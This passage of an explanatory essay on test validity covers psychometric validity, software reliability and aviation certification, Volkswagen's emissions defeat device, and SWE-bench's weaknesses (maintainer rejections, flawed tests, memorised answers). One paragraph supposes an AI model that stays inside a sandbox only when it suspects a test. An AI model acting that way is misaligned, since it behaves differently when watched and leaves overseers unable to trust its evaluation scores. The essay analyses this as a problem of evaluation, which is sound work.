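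In 1954 the American Psychological Association published recommendations that listed four types of validity. Two concerned correlations with other measures, one concerned content, and the fourth was construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl explained at length the following year. They recommended investigating it mainly when no other measure or body of content could define the ability being tested. In 1957 Jane Loevinger argued that construct validity was the whole of validity from a scientific point of view. She compared the correlational approach to learning to boil an egg by trial and error, without learning any chemistry.

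Samuel Messick made the unified view of validity standard. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994), he called the division of validity into separate types fragmented and incomplete. He wanted testers to combine all their evidence, including evidence from directly probing how people handle the questions, into one judgement about what a score means.

The main American reference on testing is now *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement publish jointly. Its 2014 edition defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of test scores. By this definition, Benny's marks may have been good evidence that he could do the exercises in a unit but poor evidence that he was ready to build on them. Stephen Sireci and José-Luis Padilla list the five kinds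 of evidence that the Standards recognise: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

Response processes are what people do to arrive at their answers. The 1999 edition of the Standards already required evidence about them whenever an interpretation depends on an assumption about how test takers think. Few researchers collect it. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, cite one review in which only 1.8% of validity papers studied response processes, and another, of medical outcome measures, in which 14% of validation studies did. Their own search of journals since 1999 found 63 papers.

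### Asking people how they did it

In a think-aloud interview, a person says what they are thinking while working on a problem. In a cognitive interview, the researcher asks how the person understood the task. Ketterlin-Geller, Haider and McMurrer used think-alouds to study how young children solved problems on a mathematics test, and cognitive interviews to check whether the questions measured the intended skill. Ercikan and Pellegrino, in *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments*, add eye movements, response times and records of what people click on. These are easier to collect once a test is on a computer, but they support narrower conclusions. For example, the developers of a Massachusetts test for adult learners used response times to check whether people were guessing without reading the questions. Response times could not have revealed a rule like Benny's,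 since a wrong rule may take as long to apply as a right one.

Interviews take a lot of time. David Hestenes interviewed 16 graduate students about the inventory questions they had missed, and most interviews lasted more than half an hour. At half an hour each, interviewing all 186 students in Harvard's regular course would take 93 hours. Those students took an average of 23 minutes to complete the whole inventory, and they could all take it at once.

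Giving marks for working is an easier compromise, because the pupil writes down the steps and the examiner reads them later. But this evidence of process, like a test score, depends on the choice of questions. To multiply 8 by .4, Benny multiplied 8 by 4 and counted one decimal place, as schools teach. His working would have earned full marks on all eight multiplications in the invented test, and only the additions would have exposed his wrong rules.

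Examiners may also disagree about how many marks a pupil's working deserves. Suppose a question carries one mark for method and one for the answer, and Benny writes "3 + 4 = 7, so .07". One examiner gives him the method mark for adding the digits correctly, and another gives him nothing because he used the wrong rule to place the decimal point. On a paper with ten such questions, they would differ by half the total marks. A detailed marking scheme reduces the disagreement, and a second marker can detect it, but paying two people to mark every script doubles the cost. The Standards therefore treat markers' thinking as something to investigate too, to make sure that they apply only the intended criteria.

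In an oral examination, the examiner can choose each question based on the previous answer. When Benny said that 4/11 was 1.5, Erlwanger asked whether turning the fraction upside down would matter, and Benny said it would not. Candidates are harder to compare this way because each faces different questions. The examiner may also help them. The people who questioned Clever Hans gave him the answers without knowing it, and a raised eyebrow could do the same for a student. Some help is deliberate. Three of the graduate students Hestenes interviewed did not understand Newton's third law, which says that two interacting objects exert equal and opposite forces on each other. He questioned them until they found and corrected their own mistakes, so they understood the law better after the interview than when they took the test.

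## Aircraft and car software: where passing tests was not enough

An engineer can run a program through millions of test cases, far more than a teacher could set a pupil like Benny. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) argued that even that many tests may not be enough, because testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

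His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There were 2^54 possible multiplications and each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so users needed all of them to be right.

Dijkstra's "never" is a slight exaggeration. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on his remark, points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input, if there are few enough. A chip that performs a billion multiplications a second could check Dijkstra's circuit this way in about seven months. But computers now routinely multiply 64-bit numbers, and trying every pair at that speed would take about 10^22 years.

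Dijkstra concluded that engineers must look inside a program to convince anyone that it is correct, which is also why people still review AI-written patches that pass their tests. He added that large programs need very reliable parts. If a program has 1,000 parts and each has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

### How long a test would have to run

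An aircraft maker might settle for showing that failures are very rare. A critical system on a civil airliner is usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10^−9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a reason for this strict limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

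In the same year two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing such a requirement would take. They treated the software as a black box that receives K inputs an hour and gets each one wrong with probability p. The chance that it gets through t hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(Kt). Because p is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−Kpt). Writing λ for Kp, the failure rate per hour, gives

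P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt).

Suppose an examiner wants 99% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit λ. She needs a test so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would get through it only 1% of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.01, so t = ln(100) / λ ≈ 4.6 / λ.

For a limit of 10^−9 failures per hour, the program must run for 4.6 × 10^9 hours, or about 525,000 years, without failing. Lowering the required confidence to 95% would shorten this only to about 342,000 years. Running for 10,000 hours without failure, which takes more than a year, supports only the claim that the rate is below 4.6 × 10^−4 per hour. That upper limit is about one failure every 2,200 hours, or 460,000 times the permitted rate.

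Testing several copies at once divides the time by the number of copies. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies, and testing ten would still take more than 50,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will last another t hours is

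t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run that long without a failure, or start with a strong belief that it was good. That belief has to come from something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the program.

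Fixing each bug as it turns up does not solve the problem, because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first and those that rarely cause failures remain. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, nearly 12 times as much testing lengthened the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

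Engineers also tried having separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would if failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Measuring how often versions fail together would take as long as testing a single program.

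### When testing is enough

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, so the result no longer holds once somebody changes the program. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, add the conditions that testers must notice every failure and that the program must receive the same mix of inputs in use as in the test.

They use "the same" to mean identical. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. Records of normal use would not include that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sent it, the software would occasionally fail, despite its perfect record.

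Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. One well-chosen outcome test exposed a dependency that years of ordinary running might never have revealed.

Testing alone can also be enough when the requirement is less strict. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, 46,000 demands without a failure would support a claim of that failure rate with 99% confidence, and engineers can simulate that many. Butler and Finelli make another exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could be enough even for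 a failure probability of 10^−9 over ten hours. This exception does not cover flight control systems, which receive at least ten inputs a second.

Faster computers have made longer simulated tests possible. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts this but points out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the results makes mistakes. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that developers should still measure reliability where they can, because those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

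### How aviation answered: DO-178C

Regulators had to approve aircraft without half a million years of testing. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, depended on digital flight controls. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the A320's software, although it had certified the aircraft.

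The industry responded by examining how developers produced the software. RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, published its first guidelines, DO-178, in 1982. It replaced them with DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C in 2011. The committee behind an early edition said it had set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence.

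DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and Level D software must meet 26.

Much of the evidence concerns requirements, which are written statements of what the software must do. Reviewers check that these are clear and consistent, and that the design and code meet them. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do many of these checks. Developers must also provide traceability, which means that an auditor can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and can follow each piece of code back to a requirement. Developers must explain any code that has no corresponding requirement.

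Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a requirement allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is at idle, but the programmer types "or" instead of "and". Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would cover both outcomes of the decision but miss the bug, because the code gives the right result in each case. Level A requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. These tests must include cases where only one condition is true, which expose the mistake.

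Structural coverage therefore uses process evidence to improve an outcome test. The developer looks inside the program to find what the tests missed, then judges the new tests by their results, as before.

### Does a good process show that the product is good?

Airliners have a good safety record, and many people credit the certification of their software. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council agreed that the record is excellent but doubted that the certification standard deserves all the credit. It thought that much of the benefit might come from the industry's safety culture, with its attention to detail and aversion to risk.

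The National Research Council had some evidence for this doubt. One study compared software that had met Level A of DO-178B, the edition then in force, with software that had met Level B, and found no discernible difference in the number of remaining defects, many of which were serious and safety-related. Since the levels differ mainly in Level A's stricter coverage rule, the council inferred that the rule did little to help find serious defects. This inference is not conclusive, because Level A software may be harder to write. But in a survey the committee cited, 59% of respondents said this kind of testing rarely revealed errors, and another 12% said it never did.

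Certified software could also fail in flight. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur warned its pilot that it was both flying too fast and close to stalling. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and tried to descend, but the automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet. He returned to Perth and landed safely. A sensor had failed, and the unit that used it had recorded the failure in memory. Because of a software flaw, the unit did not check the sensor's status again after the power was switched off and on. A test would have caught the flaw only if it included that sequence of events.

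The committee had clearer evidence from computer security. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars putting Windows 2000 through the Common Criteria, an international security certification. Windows Server 2003 had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities before it was certified. Its developers had used other methods, including software that searches code for errors. The comparison comes from Microsoft, and one committee member had taken part in the work. If the comparison is right, some processes do improve software, but certification is a poor guide to which ones.

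The committee concluded that a rigorous process is essential but "is not per se evidence of dependability". Littlewood and Strigini had made a related point in 1993 with a formula. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and an observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed on the next one is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, or about 92%. Even this is too high, since nobody could have confirmed that the first ten products met a limit of 10^−9.

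The National Research Council wanted developers to present a dependability case, an argument that independent experts can check. The developer must say exactly which properties the system will have and under what conditions, and support that claim with both tests and analysis of the design and code. Process still matters, for example in proving that the software installed in the aircraft is the version the engineers tested. The committee also urged developers to keep critical parts small and simple, because the cost of a convincing case rises quickly with complexity.

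A soldier's GPS receiver in Afghanistan shows why the claim has to concern the real world. The soldier had entered the coordinates for an air strike when he noticed the battery was low. He changed it and pressed "Fire". The device had reset its coordinates to its own position after the battery change, as its designers intended, and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. Tests against the designers' specification would have passed, and even a machine-checked proof would have shown only that the program matched that specification. A dependability case would have had to include a claim such as "the device never sends its own position as a target", and anyone trying to support that claim would have had reason to ask what happens after a battery change.

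Some engineers took the reliability arithmetic to show that DO-178B was right not to ask for a rate of 10^−9, since nobody can demonstrate one. Littlewood and Strigini had paraphrased the standard's position as "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted" because proof was impossible. In 2011 they replied that a calculation is useful if it shows how little confidence anyone can justify, because society can then openly accept a higher risk or decide not to use the system. They also argued that good practice is a different kind of evidence from a clean test. It makes the software less likely to have any dangerous bug, but is little guide to how often the software will fail if it has one.

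Their reply is persuasive about what the evidence can prove, but a regulator still has to decide which aircraft may fly. Records of requirements, reviews and coverage are a better basis for that decision than a test result alone, even if nobody can turn them into a failure rate.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The reliability arithmetic assumes that a program works the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen deliberately sold cars whose software worked differently in tests than on the road.

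Regulators in the United States and Europe measured a car's exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car had to follow a fixed, published schedule of speeds. One American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Results were comparable because every car followed the same schedule, but this also meant manufacturers knew exactly what a test would look like.

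Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and measuring their emissions on the road. They did the work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, and published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on the dynamometer. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road too, so the limit was achievable in ordinary driving. California's regulator investigated, and on 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of evading its tests.

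The road measurements did not reveal how the cars passed in the laboratory. Contag, Li and colleagues explained this in *How They Did It* (2017) by analysing the firmware, the software built into the engine's control unit. They found a function labelled an "acoustic condition" that decided whether the car might be undergoing a test.

When the engine started, the function checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. In one version, the temperatures had to be between −50 and 140 °C and the pressure at least 795 hectopascals. These limits excluded little except high altitude. If the conditions were met, the software treated the drive as a possible test and tracked the distance covered against the time elapsed. Each known test had an upper and a lower curve for distance over time, and a car following the test's schedule would stay between them. Once the car had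 gone outside every pair of curves, the software ruled out a test and switched to its normal driving mode.

Later versions had ten pairs of curves instead of seven. Three of the pairs also had a steering wheel check, because a car on rollers does not need to turn corners. For these three, the software also ruled out a test if the wheel was held more than 20 degrees from the centre for over a second.

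The system was designed to err toward classifying ordinary driving as a test. That error only made the car run cleanly for a while, but classifying a test as ordinary driving could have exposed Volkswagen.

In driving mode the software used different settings for the engine and its emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had practical reasons to prefer these settings. Sending exhaust gas back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but Volkswagen had to meet a standard of 120,000.

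Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for the same logic elsewhere. It found potential defeat devices, the legal term for such mechanisms, in 406 of 926 firmware images covering eight years. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. They saw strong evidence in both cases that Bosch, which made the control units, had written the code and the carmakers had enabled it. Some of their documents came from car enthusiasts who trade them online. The researchers could not be certain that these documents were authentic, but they checked that the key parts matched the firmware.

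More laboratory tests of the same kind would never have caught Volkswagen. A clean car and a car with this software would both pass every time, so by Bayes' rule a thousand passes would be no better evidence of a clean car than one. Road tests, which also measured outcomes, did catch it. Analysis of the firmware revealed the mechanism and provided evidence of intent. High emissions on the road could have come from a faulty part or hard driving, but the firmware contained the curves of the official test schedules, which nobody would put there by accident.

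Reading the code is not always practical, since a premium car can contain 100 million lines of it. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* therefore sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emissions using vehicle tests alone, and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars. Investigators who use it still need some idea of what the software might be responding to. In the early 1990s, for example, General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran on a richer fuel mixture and exceeded the carbon monoxide limit when the air conditioning was on. Official tests took place with it off, but an examiner who suspected the change could have found it by repeating the test with the air conditioning on.

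The European Union had begun work on a road test before the scandal. The test became compulsory for new car models in September 2017 and for all new cars in September 2019, alongside the laboratory test. Portable instruments measure the exhaust for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways. The rules at first allowed diesel cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and later reduced this to 1.43 times. Because traffic and weather vary, the results are harder to compare than laboratory results, but no two tests follow the same curve.

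### AI models that recognise tests

An AI model may recognise a test even though nobody programmed it to, and some models have written during a task that they suspected it was a test. Suppose an examiner puts such a model in a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, and checks whether it stays inside. A model that stays inside only when it suspects a test could score as well as one that always stays inside, and further tests would not reveal the difference if the model recognised them too. The suspicion therefore makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict from its scores, though it does not prove that the model behaves worse there. Investigators cannot settle that question by finding a few lines of code, as they did with Volkswagen, because a model's behaviour comes from training and not from rules that a programmer wrote.

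## SWE-bench: code that passes its tests and is then reviewed

Dijkstra warned that tests can reveal bugs but never rule them out, and this also applies to code written by AI. From 2024 until early 2026, AI companies announcing a new model usually quoted its score on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark grades code with a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run a program and compare what it does with what it should do.

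### How a patch passes

Each task comes from a real problem reported on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The model receives the report, known as an issue, and the project's code from before anyone fixed the problem, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

An automatic grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and check that the patch has not broken anything they cover. The patch must pass every test in both groups.

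The programmer who wrote the original fix, known as the gold patch, also wrote the fail-to-pass tests. That programmer usually wanted to confirm that the fix worked, and had no reason to write tests that would accept every good fix and reject every bad one.

Some tests in the first version of SWE-bench (2023) were unfair. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable measure. They come from 12 Python projects, nearly half from the web framework Django. The reviewers thought an experienced engineer could complete 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour.

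### What maintainers thought of the patches

An open-source project's maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into its main code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests. METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

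The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the automatic grader. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, without being told which patches came from people. They worked on GitHub as usual, except that they could not run the projects' automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the models to write any.

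The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although their own projects had already merged all of them. A rejection was therefore weak evidence that a patch was bad. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. The automatic scores needed no adjustment, because all the gold patches pass the tests.

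On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Those gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 22.7%, or 33.4% after dividing by 0.68. On these averages, maintainers would reject about 42% of passing patches even after the adjustment. METR describes the share as "roughly half".

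The size of the gap is uncertain because the baseline is based on 47 patches. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR also admits that maintainers may have recognised some gold patches, since these were already part of their projects. If this made the maintainers more generous, the true baseline is lower and the gap is smaller.

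### Why they rejected patches that had passed

METR asked for the main reason for each rejection. Some patches had a core functional failure, meaning they did not fix the problem or contained bugs. Others broke unrelated code. Most of the rest had poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

The kinds of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the additional passing patches for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

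The maintainers' objections went beyond style. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that functional errors caused "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. METR also got very similar results with a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

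METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The models are also old now.

The study is weaker evidence about progress. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but this difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level. When METR included only models that had led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, commented that AI abilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that rate, closing a tenfold gap would take 10 to 20 months.

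### Stronger tests catch some of the bad patches

A better outcome test would have exposed some of these failures without a maintainer's review. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a Django task that involved giving a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only the password "secret". Twenty-five patches from AI agents passed it without converting the password to text, so they would fail if the password was stored as a number.

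Yu and colleagues used a language model to write extra tests in two stages. They first looked for code that a fix affected but the existing tests never ran, and added tests that ran it. Then they had the model write subtly wrong patches that still passed the tests, and added tests to catch those.

They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, all from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. An earlier study of three systems, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), had found that only 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

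The tests were no better in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with larger, harder tasks, of which the best agent then solved only about 46%. Yu and colleagues were able to strengthen its tests about as often as those of SWE-bench Verified.

### Strict tests reject good patches

The automatic grader also rejects some correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3, released in 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

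In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one specific solution. One task, for example, was to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task had not requested. For one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original fix and its tests covered three separate issues, but the model was told about only one.

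Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests across the whole benchmark. They gave two AI models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a task when both models answered no. On tasks that people had already classified, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro.

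Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests, enough to raise some agents' scores by 12 points. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because loosening a test can let bad patches through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that had seemed fair, 29% of the failed patches passed.

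METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks, which it had not chosen at random, and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. If tests reject valid patches as often as Aggarwal and Hu's figures suggest, maintainers would have accepted some of the failed patches, and the gap in METR's result would be smaller.

The two kinds of error can cancel out in a score while still making individual results unreliable. Suppose an agent writes correct patches for 70 of 100 tasks. If strict tests reject 10 of those and weak tests accept 10 of the 30 wrong ones, the agent still scores 70%, but one in seven of the patches that passed is wrong and one in three of those that failed is correct.

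The errors an audit finds tend to depend on how its sample was chosen. OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, where overly strict tests would show up. Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed, so they found weak tests.

Tests added to catch incorrect patches can end up rejecting correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS researchers checked their own new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the gold patch. The researchers revised or removed these tests before reporting their results.

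### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI also stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the test's questions or answers. The projects, their bug reports and the fixes are all public.

OpenAI noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One required adding a setting called `edit_only` to Django, which the task did not clearly ask for. In its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django had added a setting with that name in about version 4.1. Passing such a task suggests that the model relied on memory, because someone working only from the issue would probably fail.

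OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models to try to draw out what they remembered about the tasks. All three had seen at least some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's problem and gold patch, including the line numbers, from only its ID number.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited these tasks and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew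 its recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The human engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. Both figures could be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

### Newer benchmarks

The company Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks of its DeepSWE benchmark from scratch, so no model could have seen a published fix. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, each task has a hand-written grader that checks what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve also reviewed a sample of results from SWE-Bench Pro and found about a third of the verdicts wrong.

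Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers listed the faults that would stop them from merging a patch, and a patch with any of these faults scores zero. Other patches are graded on points such as readability, partly by a language model. If the agent has to write its own tests, the grader checks that they fail on the unrepaired code.

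One task asked for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that would print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model when the benchmark came out in June 2026, printed the first line of a long warning with the function but sent the other lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer treated this as a reason not to merge.

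Scores have risen since then, and the benchmark has become harder. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with the results of any audits, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the tasks with no known problems. This would help readers judge the benchmark, but it would not show them how a model produced a particular patch.

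### Reading the code and watching its author

METR's maintainers could see much more than the automatic grader checks, but they too had only the finished patch. Inspecting this product differs from testing its behaviour, because a reader can object to code that runs perfectly, as the maintainer did with the warnings. It still provides no process evidence, because a patch contains no record of what its author read, tried or remembered.

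The same code can be process evidence in one investigation and a product in another. When Contag and colleagues read Volkswagen's firmware, they learned how the cars had passed the emissions test, because the firmware controlled the engine during the test. To learn how Bosch's engineers came to write it, they would have needed other evidence, such as emails or early drafts. Similarly, a maintainer who reads an AI model's patch learns how the patch works but not how the model arrived at it.

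In the task that Gemini 3 Flash recited, Django had been accepting usernames that ended with an invisible line break, and the fix was to change a character or two in each of two lines. A programmer who understood the problem could write the same patch as a model that remembered it. A maintainer would have good reason to merge the patch from either, because Django had merged this same fix. Reading the patch could not have revealed the contamination, which OpenAI found by asking the model what it remembered.

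Whether the model remembered a published fix makes no difference to Django's users, since the bug is gone, but it matters to a company that uses the model's score to predict how it will do on private code, where there is no such fix to remember.

### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. He calls this understanding a theory and holds that it exists only in the programmers' minds. He regards the code and its documentation as by-products, and thinks that even someone who read the whole program would miss the theory, which is the most important thing about it.

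Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do something and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, explain why the part is written as it is, and work out how best to change the program to make it do something new.

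His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code and extensive design notes, and could ask for advice. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first group's help, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

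Naur concluded that a programmer can usually make a given change in many ways, "all correct" if one looks only at the code and what it does. Some of these fit the theory of the program and others clash with it, and only people who have the theory can tell which. This describes the `LOG_WARNING` case well and explains why METR needed maintainers rather than just good programmers.

By Naur's account, a review can reveal that a patch does not fit the maintainer's theory of the program. But a patch that fits may still come from an author who has no such theory and who copied the style of nearby code, remembered the gold patch or was lucky. A clumsy patch is only weak evidence that its author lacks a theory, since somebody who understands the program may be in a hurry.

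Naur's evidence is limited to two cases that he had seen or heard about, and his strongest claim, that nobody could rebuild the theory of a program from its documentation alone, now looks doubtful. AI models have never worked alongside Django's or pytest's programmers, yet maintainers accepted some of the models' patches. This does not decisively refute Naur's claim, because the gold patches in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average, and the models had probably seen years of public discussion of these projects in training. But it suggests that, for small repairs, a text can convey more of the theory than Naur allowed, or that such repairs need less of it.

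His definition suggests two alternatives to reading the patch more closely. An examiner could ask the author why the patch is written as it is and what would have to change if the requirements did. Maintainers often do this in ordinary reviews, but METR's study left it out because the models could not reply. The examiner could also request a series of further changes, without announcing them in advance, and see whether the author can build on the earlier work or has to keep working around it. This would be an outcome test, and a request to send warnings to a file could expose the difference between the two ways of printing a warning.

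## The AI Scientist and what peer review checks

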